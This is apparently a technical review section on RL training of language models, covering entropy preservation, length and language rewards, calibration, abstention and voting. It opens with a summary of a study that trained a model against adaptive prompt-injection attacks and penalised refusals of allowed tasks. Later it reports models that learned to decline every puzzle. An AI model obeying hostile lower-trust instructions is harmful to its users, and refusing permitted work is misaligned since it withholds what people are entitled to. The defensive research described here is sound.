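Training can make a model better at both resisting hostile instructions and carrying out allowed requests if it penalizes failures of both kinds. In *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between a trusted instruction and a hostile, less trusted one. A program checked each reply, and a second model kept searching for new attacks on the current version of GPT-5-Mini. Refusing counted as failure on tasks that looked forbidden but were allowed, such as revealing a password that the trusted instruction described as not confidential.

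Resistance to human attackers who adapted to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On the researchers' own test of harmless requests that looked forbidden, the score rose from 0.79 to 1.00. The score on a similar test from another source barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, so the larger gain may partly reflect practice on similar tasks. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, and its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

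## How can training preserve a variety of solutions?

Training that narrows a model's solutions to mathematics problems can remove approaches it needs for harder ones, although narrowing its replies to harmful requests can make it safer. Researchers have proposed many changes to the training update to preserve a variety of solutions. Some control how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and others control how it divides probability among whole solutions. Most of the methods below raise pass@k, but the studies rarely check whether the trained model succeeds every time it repeats a task.

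### Different wording or a different solution?

Suppose one model always solves an equation by factoring and has 16 equally likely ways to word the solution. Another model uses factoring half the time and the quadratic formula the other half, with 8 equally likely wordings for each. Both spread their probability evenly over 16 replies, so both have an entropy of log 16 = 2.77, although only the second uses two methods.

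*Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates these two kinds of variety. For correct solutions with valid reasoning,

$$H(Y) = H(Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\big[H(Y \mid Z)\big]$$

where Y is the full reply and Z is the strategy it uses. The first term measures variety of strategy and the second measures variety of wording within a strategy. The terms are 0 and 2.77 for the first model, and 0.69 and 2.08 for the second. Taking the exponential of the first term gives the effective number of strategies, which is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second.

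A method that raises entropy might increase either term, or only add variety to wrong answers. The paper trained two sizes of Qwen model with six training objectives, several designed to preserve entropy. In all 12 models compared, failed attempts had higher average token entropy than successful ones. The effective number of strategies fell at least slightly in every trained model where the paper could measure it. Each objective had only one training run per model size, so small differences between objectives mean little.

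Studies differ in what they count as a new solution. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* counts distinct sequences of up to five tokens, so rewording a solution is enough to raise its diversity score. Lochab and colleagues count the mathematical expressions that appear in one correct solution but not in the others. Their measure ignores the surrounding prose, though a renamed variable would presumably still count as new. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* sorts solutions by strategy, using a fixed procedure that people audited. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use tasks in which the verifier can identify the type of solution. This is the most objective of the four approaches, but it works only where somebody can write such a verifier.

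### Can accuracy rise without a loss of entropy?

The weight α in entropy regularization is difficult to choose, because a large value makes entropy climb rapidly and a small one does nothing. Adaptive entropy regularization adjusts the weight during training, rather like a thermostat:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k < \delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \beta & \text{if } H_k < \delta\\ c_k - \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

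Here H_k is the entropy at step k, δ is the target and β is the size of each adjustment.

*Revisiting Entropy* used this method to test the claim that a policy has to trade entropy for reward. The researchers set the target to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy before training, 0.366, then trained the model with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, while accuracy kept rising. The table compares this run with other methods on the same model. The mathematics columns average five tests, and all scores are percentages.

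| Training | Final entropy | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, 64 attempts | Programming, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 20.4 | 68.4 | 3.6 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 |
| Adaptive entropy, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
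| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 7.6 |

Single-attempt accuracy more than doubled although entropy ended only slightly below its starting level. A given gain in reward therefore doesn't always require the entropy loss predicted by the law described earlier, which was fitted to runs without entropy controls. But preserving entropy hardly improved single-attempt accuracy. The adaptive method beat ordinary GRPO by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

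The gains at 64 attempts are larger, between 2.5 and 4.6 points over GRPO with four updates per batch. GRPO with one update per batch achieved most of that gain without any special method, reaching 74.4%, though it scored 0.9 points lower on one attempt. With several updates per batch, the later updates use rollouts from an older version of the policy, which speeds up the loss of entropy.

Preserving entropy lowered performance outside mathematics. Ordinary GRPO with four updates scored 12.4% on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, and every method that kept more entropy scored lower. The training data included no programming, so this was a side effect, which nobody has yet explained.

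The researchers did not report pass^k, so their results do not show whether preserving entropy makes answers more repeatable. They did find that it helped calibration. They trained models with four fixed entropy weights, from −0.001, which speeds up entropy collapse, to 0.002. Models with higher weights were less overconfident, and the gap between the probabilities they gave to correct and incorrect replies narrowed less. Because the researchers set the weights themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated models. However, they measured token probabilities, and a model's stated confidence might behave differently.

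### Letting rare tokens grow faster

The clip in GRPO normally stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has grown by 20% in one round. The *Clip-Higher* rule from DAPO raises the upper limit but leaves the lower one alone:

$$\text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2,\quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$$

If a token's probability grows by the full limit each round, it takes 13 rounds to go from 1% to 10% under the usual rule and 10 under this one. The change helps rare tokens most, because a token already at 90% has almost no room to grow.

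Clip-Higher has no target for entropy, so entropy can drift. In the table above, it ended well above its starting level. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, make the limit depend on the token's current probability p:

$$\varepsilon(p) = \alpha p + \beta, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

With invented values of α = −0.2 and β = 0.3, a token with a probability of 1% could become about 30% more likely in a round, while one at 90% could become only 12% more likely. This rule raises entropy when applied to the upper limit, but reduces it when applied to the lower limit, because training can then push down rare tokens from failed attempts further. One of the researchers' schedules applies the rule to the upper limit in the first half of training and to the lower limit in the second half, so that the model explores first and narrows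 its choices later.

With this schedule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 51.4% with GRPO and 53.6% with Clip-Higher. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the gain over GRPO was less than one point. Clip-Higher beat GRPO by about 2 points here but lost to it by 1 point in *Revisiting Entropy*, which used the same starting model.

These scores are averages over repeated samples, so they measure single-attempt accuracy. Pass@32 was also better than GRPO's, but that comparison used checkpoints from the middle of training, before the schedule had brought entropy back down. It therefore doesn't show that the finished model kept the extra coverage. There is also no evidence yet that the method makes results more consistent from run to run.

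### Restraining the tokens that lower entropy most

Instead of changing the limit for every token, training can restrain the few tokens that do most to reduce entropy. Cui and colleagues, who derived the covariance formula for the fall in entropy, proposed two methods that rank each sampled token by its contribution to the covariance:

$$c_t = \big(\log \pi(y_t) - \overline{\log \pi}\big)\big(A_t - \bar{A}\big)$$

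where the bars denote averages over the batch. The score is high for common tokens in successful attempts and for rare tokens in failed ones. *Clip-Cov* removes the update for a small random selection of high-scoring tokens. *KL-Cov* keeps the update but penalizes those tokens for moving away from their previous probabilities. In the settings that *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists, KL-Cov penalizes only the top 0.02% of tokens, or 2 in every 10,000.

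Clip-Cov had the best 64-attempt score in the table above. It beat GRPO with the same number of updates by 4.6 points and matched its single-attempt accuracy. *What Broke & Why* also reports that Clip-Cov worked for training an agent after several other approaches had failed. Entropy settled into a narrow band and declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

KL-Cov's results vary more. Lochab and colleagues compared it with GRPO on three models. Its average pass@64 differed from GRPO's by −0.8, +2.0 and +1.9 points, and its single-attempt accuracy by −0.6, +1.4 and −2.4 points.

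Clip-Cov can also fail completely. In one run of a 7-billion-parameter model in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Replies ran to the maximum length, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every rollout failed, the groups contained no differences in reward to learn from, and restraining a few tokens could not restart learning. Among the paper's 3-billion-parameter models, the one trained with Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy, so a good result at one scale does not guarantee stable training at another.

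### REPO, ADAPO and rounding errors

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, present two methods developed mainly at Apple. The first, REPO, changes the advantage of each token:

$$A_{\text{REPO}} = A - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(a) - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi]\big)$$

Tokens that are rarer than average get a higher advantage, and more common ones get a lower one. The tested version, REPO-R, makes this correction proportional to the size of the original advantage. In practice, it multiplies a positive advantage by 1 − ζ log π(a) and a negative one by 1 + ζ log π(a). With ζ = 0.05, the largest value allowed, a token with a probability of 1% gets 1.23 times the usual reward in a successful attempt and 0.77 times the usual penalty in a failed one. For a token with a probability of 90%, the reward and penalty are both within 1% of their usual values.

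After each round, a controller doubles ζ if entropy is below its starting level and halves ζ if entropy is above it. If ζ becomes very small, its sign can flip, so the controller can also lower entropy. The second method, ADAPO, similarly adjusts the upper clipping limit, raising or lowering it by 5% per round between 0.2 and 0.32.

The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over three training runs. AppWorld tests agents that write code to operate simulated apps. RLOO is a simpler algorithm that updates the model only once per batch of rollouts.

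| Algorithm | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Entropy change on AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | 46% | 51% | 36% | −57% |
| DAPO | 73% | 52% | 43% | 31% | +298% |
| REPO-R | 73% | 54% | 49% | 35% | +7% |
| ADAPO | 78% | 58% | 46% | 34% | +102% |
| RLOO | 77% | 61% | 53% | 39% | −36% |

REPO-R and ADAPO clearly beat GRPO on AppWorld but not on AIME. Petrenko and colleagues argue that AppWorld requires more exploration, whereas earlier training had already optimized the Qwen3 models heavily for AIME. RLOO had the best scores in three of the four test columns even though it lost about a third of its entropy on AppWorld, which complicates the case for preserving entropy. Learning from fresh rollouts may matter more than the entropy level, which would also fit the result for GRPO with one update per batch. Training on fresh rollouts is slower,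 because generating rollouts and updating the model can no longer run in parallel.

Entropy control helped more when training continued on a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AIME-style problems and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. GRPO models did poorly in the second stage, while DAPO and REPO-R models could still explore and improve. The reported spreads measure variation between separately trained models, not how often a single model succeeds when it repeats the same task, so this experiment doesn't show that entropy control improves run-to-run consistency either.

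Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding causes some entropy collapse. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16 before it calculates the ratio ρ used for clipping. For a token with a probability of 1%, neighboring BF16 values of the log-probability are about 0.03 apart, so rounding can change the ratio by up to 3%. They prove that the rounded ratio is too high on average. This reduces entropy because rare tokens in successful attempts reach the upper limit too early and tokens in failed attempts reach the lower limit too late.

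The researchers' formula gives an average bias of less than 0.01% for such a token, so the variation among individual errors probably matters more. Rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens. Even so, when the researchers removed this rounding step and trained in the more precise FP16 format, DAPO on Qwen3-8B switched from losing entropy to gaining it rapidly. Some of the entropy collapse that other studies attribute to an algorithm may therefore come from the software that ran it.

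### Spreading probability over correct solutions

An entropy bonus also rewards variety among wrong answers. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, rewards variety only among correct ones. Let Z be the total probability of a correct reply, q the way the policy divides that probability among correct replies, and u an even division. The objective is

$$\log Z - \tau\,\text{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

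where τ sets the strength of the penalty for an uneven division. In practice, UCPO takes the advantage that GRPO would give to the n correct rollouts and redistributes it with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_j 1/q_j}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct and one of these is four times as probable as the other. GRPO gives both correct rollouts an advantage of +1.73. With τ = 0.5, UCPO gives the more probable one +1.21 and the less probable one +2.25, and their total stays the same.

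The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with pass@1 first and pass@64 second, in percent.

| Starting model | GRPO | Entropy bonus | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 41.6 / 75.0 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 31.4 / 69.0 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. It barely changed single-attempt accuracy in the two larger models but lowered it by 2 points in the smallest. The share of mathematical expressions unique to one correct solution was 0.182 with GRPO, 0.215 with UCPO and 0.154 with the entropy bonus. The entropy bonus result supports the view that extra token entropy does not necessarily produce new solutions.

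UCPO's theory treats each q_i as the probability of a strategy, but the weights use the probability of the exact reply. An unusual wording of a familiar method therefore also gets more weight. Long replies can differ in probability by factors of many thousands, so without a correction for length, most of the extra weight could go to a single odd reply. The rise in unique expressions suggests that the method does more than encourage rewording, but it doesn't show how much more.

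Lochab and colleagues also prove that dividing probability evenly among correct solutions is safest if some of them might stop working. Suppose a policy has three correct solutions and one becomes unavailable. If the policy divides its probability evenly, it keeps 67% on working solutions whichever one it loses, while a policy split 90/5/5 could keep only 10%. This result links variety to dependable output when circumstances change, but it doesn't address repeated runs of the same task.

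A model can become less consistent across repeated runs even if its single-attempt accuracy stays the same. Of the two models with 70% accuracy compared earlier, the one with the higher pass@5 had a much lower pass^5. Lochab and colleagues' main results don't include pass^k, so they don't show whether UCPO made the models less consistent. Any study that reports pass@64 already has enough samples to calculate pass^k.

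### Choosing a target distribution

UCPO is an example of distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how to divide the probability and trains the policy towards that division. The target need not be even. For the earlier model that used algebra twice as often as trial and error, an even target would divide the successes 50/50, and a target that preserves the existing proportions would divide them 67/33. Lochab and colleagues describe a method called LAD that preserves the existing proportions, but they don't test it in their experiments, so their results can't show which target is better.

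The choice of divergence also matters. The usual KL penalty averages over replies from the new policy, so a method that the policy has stopped using hardly affects it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reverses the direction:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose the reference model used two methods equally often. If the new policy uses the second only once in 1,000 attempts, the usual penalty is 0.69 and the reversed one is 2.76. If it uses the second once in a million attempts, the usual penalty is still 0.69 but the reversed one is 6.21. The reversed penalty keeps growing as a method disappears. The paper also proposes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and more stable alternative. The paper applies either penalty only to problems on which the model should retain its abilities and lets the model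 explore freely on the others.

Both penalties preserve the variety that the reference model already has, which helps only if that model has enough. They also preserve the whole distribution of replies, including their wording, and the argument does not imply that the model will repeat its answers more reliably.

### Rehearsing each type of solution

The methods so far depend mainly on what the current policy samples, so they can do little for a correct solution that it has almost stopped producing. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead save one example of every type of correct solution the model finds during training. To identify the types, they built ModeBench, a set of tasks in five domains in which the verifier returns both whether a reply is correct and which type of solution it contains. Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct replies are of different types:

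$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where q_c is the share of correct replies of type c. Two equally common types give 0.5, and an 80/20 split gives 0.32. Unlike a count of distinct answers, this measure does not rise simply because the model is right more often.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, reduced the measure in 14 of 15 comparisons, each averaged over five training runs. On the Python tasks, the number of test problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to as few as 22. Current frontier models also produce very little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol found a valid coloring in all 1,024 attempts at a set of graph-coloring problems, but 95.1% of pairs of attempts at the same problem gave the same coloring. It is unclear how much of this reinforcement learning caused, because there is no version of the model from before that training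 to compare it with.

Their method, Re:Max, regularly trains the model on its saved examples with the additional loss

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\log \pi(e_c)}{|e_c|}$$

where 𝓑 is the set of saved types for a problem, e_c is the example of type c, and |e_c| is its length. A type that the model found once gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and the model produced 1.9 times as many effective types of solution. On average over the five domains, it beat eight other methods on both measures, including UCPO.

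Part of that gain may come from more practice on correct answers, since Re:Max makes extra updates. Compared with replay that practices each type of solution in proportion to how often the model found it, practicing all types equally preserved more variety but gave about the same overall correctness. So replay itself probably accounts for most of the gain in correctness, and equal practice for much of the variety.

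On average across the three domains where the comparison was possible, a KL penalty towards the starting model gave a lower pass@8 than Re:Max at the same level of variety. But the penalty did better on Python and on Pantry, a task of choosing ingredients under constraints, where the starting model already gave varied answers.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested what happens when a task changes after the model has answered. They collected eight answers, removed an ingredient or a color from the task, and checked the same answers again. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left, which is the kind of benefit that UCPO's theorem predicts for varied policies. But their main comparisons use pass@8, so they don't show how much more often a single attempt succeeds or whether it keeps succeeding.

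The effect on repeatability also depends on what counts as a type of solution. In the algebra tasks, different types are different routes to the same answer, so a model can vary its route and still give the same result every time. In graph coloring and Pantry, different types are different answers, so raising PCMD by definition makes two correct runs agree less often. A cook who wants ideas may welcome that, but a program that compares today's shopping list with yesterday's would register each difference as a change.

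## How can outputs be made dependable while reasoning stays free?

A program that compares shopping lists needs the same items in the same format every day, but the model can plan the meals differently each time. Developers can therefore require certain properties of the output and leave the rest to the model. Some include these requirements in the reward, some reward reasoning that another model or a program can use, and some don't change the training but check or combine the finished answers.

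### Rewarding a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem, with targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The reward was

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003$$

where n is the length of the reply. A correct reply that misses the target by 500 tokens loses 0.0003 × 500 = 0.15 and earns 0.85. A wrong reply of exactly the right length earns 0, and a correct one would have to miss by more than 3,333 tokens to earn less than that. Correctness therefore almost always comes first.

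The length term matters most when attempts are equally correct. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are correct, but four hit the target length and four miss it by 20 tokens. The rewards are 1 and 0.994, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. This amplification was a risk earlier, but here it teaches the model to follow the requested length. Xu therefore treats length control as a useful case of breaking ties with a small extra reward.

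The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 1% lower than the same model trained without length control. Its average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but 20% to 40% off on other subjects. The 3% figure may understate how far individual outputs were from the target, because it is based on the average length, so overshoots and undershoots can cancel.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as an upper limit. Its reward for a correct answer is α(n_target − n) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. With α again at 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.35 when it is 500 tokens over the limit and 0.65 when it is 500 under. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model without length control. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model trained with both rewards, using limits of up to 16,384 tokens.

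Control over length may fail when the test set-up changes. *SABER* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that L1-Max used 1,533 tokens on MATH with a limit of 512, and 1,545 with a limit of 3,600. In Aggarwal and Welleck's own short-reply comparison, it used 541 tokens on MATH.

SABER has four modes, from no reasoning to unlimited reasoning, and subtracts a flat 0.4 from the reward if a trace exceeds its budget. To stop the model from cutting its reasoning to almost nothing, it subtracts another 0.4 if the trace is shorter than 20% of the original model's trace. These rules can conflict. With a budget of 128 tokens and an original trace of 3,000, the minimum is 600, so every trace incurs at least one penalty. That may be why the 1.5-billion-parameter model still averaged 2,899 tokens on MATH500 in "FastThink" mode, which presumably requests the 128-token budget. That average was still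 far below the original 8,042 tokens, and accuracy rose from 78.9% to 81.4%.

### Rewards for language and instructions

DeepSeek added the language reward in *DeepSeek-R1* directly to the other rewards, so a trace with one foreign word in ten received 0.1 less than one with none. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language mixing increased as training went on without the reward, but the language stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable with the reward, and programming scores were slightly lower.

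*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that reasoning trained with GRPO drifts back to the language that dominated pretraining, which badly damages performance in languages with little training data. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found drift in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which kept to the requested language in English and Chinese but not in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu.

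The length and language rewards both restrict the reasoning trace as well as the answer. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward scores only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but its harmlessness reward covers the whole reply. Scoring only the summary doesn't fully protect the reasoning. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

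Instructions are harder to reward because a program can check some of them, such as "answer in JSON", but not others, such as "write like a sports reporter". Ren and colleagues, whose gains on IFEval came up earlier, built a reward for instructions that programs can't check, without using a stronger model as a judge. They add constraints to a prompt one at a time. The reply written after a constraint is added serves as an example of following it, and the reply written just before serves as an example of not following it. They train a small classifier on these pairs. A reply's reward is its average score over all the constraints in the prompt, with programs scoring the ones they can check and the classifier scoring the rest.

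The labels could be wrong, since a model may reply politely without being told to, but they agreed well with human judgments. The classifier took 0.3 seconds to score a group of replies, compared with 35.7 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter judge, though the judge's rankings were closer to people's. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on reasoning tests didn't change, but its AIME 2025 score fell from 38.7% to 36.0% while its score on a logic test rose.

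Ren and colleagues rewarded the model for following instructions on one set of prompts and for answering correctly on another. It therefore got no direct practice at following instructions while solving hard problems, which most models tested in MathIF failed to do. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) extends the approach to conversations and agent tasks, but its largest models also have well under 72 billion parameters.

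### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with every answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \big(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2$$

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest at q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success.

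Some other penalties for poor calibration would lead training to favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, a well-calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs the model needed to answer them. They then tested it on six other datasets. In the table, a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

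| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's scores on HotpotQA match those of a model that always claims 100% confidence. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point. On unfamiliar questions its calibration error is still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that contradicted each other.

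A separate classifier that predicts whether the RLVR model is right did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR (0.78 compared with 0.67). However, it requires running a second model. RLCR's main drawback is longer replies, averaging 249 tokens instead of 92. Leaving out the written analysis of uncertainty cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis barely helped, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

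### Rewarding "I don't know"

With the penalty for wrong answers described earlier, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty. For c = 10, that is 91%.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt is not enough to make models decline when they are unsure. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could decline. With a 100-point penalty, a model should be over 99% sure before it answers. Most models declined less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

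They then added the penalty to training. The first three columns of the table show how Qwen3.5-4B performed on hard problems from the MATH dataset. The last two, calculated from those figures, show the average score if a right answer gains 1 point and a mistake loses 1 or 10 points.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, mistake costs 1 | Score, mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
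| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The penalty of 1 is worth using, since it nearly halved the wrong answers and lost only one right answer in a hundred. The penalty of 10 makes sense only when mistakes have very serious consequences. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for declining to answer reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

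Training can make a model decline too often. On logic puzzles, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles by step 80, but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

Ideally, a single model would adjust to any penalty the user stated. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty from prompt to prompt. The share of questions it declined to answer changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. RLCR looks more flexible in principle because a user can set any threshold on the stated confidence. But in Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison, a model of that type scored lower than the specialized models whenever mistakes were penalized.

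### Rewarding reasoning that another model can finish

*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) rewards the reasoning trace without prescribing a method. Its technique, reinforcement learning with transferable reward (RLTR), cuts each trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the first part to a smaller model. If the smaller model continues to the right answer, the original trace earns a transfer reward. This reward had ten times the weight of the reward for the original model's own answer. A trace can earn it by using algebra or trial and error, as long as the partial work is clear enough for the smaller model to continue.

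They measured consistency by majority vote, taking the most common answer among several samples. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

| Model | Training | One attempt | Majority of 16 | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 71.0 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| | RLVR | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| | RLTR | 77.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 24.8 | 51.2 | 60.8 |
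| | RLVR | 50.0 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| | RLTR | 45.0 | 59.2 | 63.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a 3.6-point gain over RLVR in 64-sample majority accuracy on MATH-500. But the main Qwen model gained 2.0 points with 64 samples and 3.6 with 16. The Llama model gained 3.6 points with 64 samples, but its single-attempt accuracy was 5 points lower than with ordinary RLVR.

The results for Qwen are encouraging. RLTR also kept pass@64 almost unchanged, from 95.2% before training to 95.0% after, while RLVR lowered it to 92.2%. RLTR therefore made the model more consistent with almost no loss of coverage. It took about 7% more computation than RLVR for the same number of training steps, but it needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

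The choice of the smaller model matters, though. When a Llama model finished the Qwen model's traces, accuracy fell to 74.0% on one attempt and 82.0% by majority vote over 64 attempts, both slightly below RLVR. Training may therefore teach a model to write traces that suit the smaller model it was trained with, rather than to reason clearly in general.

### Reasoning that a program can run

A written trace doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, so an auditor may need more than a trace that another model can follow. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter model write its solutions in Prolog, a language of explicit facts and rules. A Prolog program derives the answer from those rules, so an auditor can inspect every step.

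Mellgren and colleagues conclude that accuracy and auditability conflict. The most accurate version they tested solved 89.87% of school mathematics problems, but only 1.60% of its programs had a valid logical structure. It reasoned in ordinary language and used Prolog only to output the result. In the version with the best structure, 94.67% of programs were valid, but it solved only 66.93% of the problems.

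Those two versions had the same reward and differed only in the prompt, so comparing them doesn't show the drawbacks of rewarding structure. The table compares a basic reward with one that also scores structure, for three prompts. Retries allowed up to 20 attempts and stopped at the first program that returned a number, even if the number was wrong.

| Prompt | Reward | Accuracy, one try | Accuracy, retries | Valid structure, retries |
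|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | Basic | 85.33% | 89.87% | 1.60% |
| | With structure | 64.27% | 83.73% | 89.60% |
| Every number a named fact | Basic | 34.40% | 66.93% | 94.67% |
| | With structure | 26.27% | 62.40% | 90.40% |
| Review before coding | Basic | 74.40% | 88.53% | 1.33% |
| | With structure | 72.00% | 87.73% | 91.47% |

The structure reward lowered accuracy by 21 points with one try and numbered steps. It lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, or 3 problems out of 375, with retries and a prompt to review the reasoning first. So structure and accuracy conflict in some configurations but barely in another. The structure check is also easy to pass, because a program needs only one extra rule and one arithmetic constraint. A person would still have to read the programs to find out whether they are easy to audit.

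### When voting helps

Majority voting needs no further training and places no limit on the reasoning. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, the chance that at least two of three are right is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and its tries are independent, the chance that at least two of three tries are correct is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. Taking the majority answer therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4% with three tries, and to 83.7% with five. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7% by taking the most common of 16 answers.

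Voting can help even when most attempts fail, provided the wrong answers differ from each other. Before RLVR, the Llama model in Lee and colleagues' experiment was right in 24.8% of single attempts, but the majority answer from 64 attempts was right 60.8% of the time. RLVR doubled the model's single-attempt accuracy, but the majority answer became slightly less accurate. In DeepSeek's earlier results on mathematics, however, reinforcement learning improved the majority vote's accuracy.

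Voting fails when attempts share a mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

where ρ is the average correlation between two votes. With ρ = 0.2, 64 votes have the same variance as 4.7 independent ones, and no number of votes can do better than 5.

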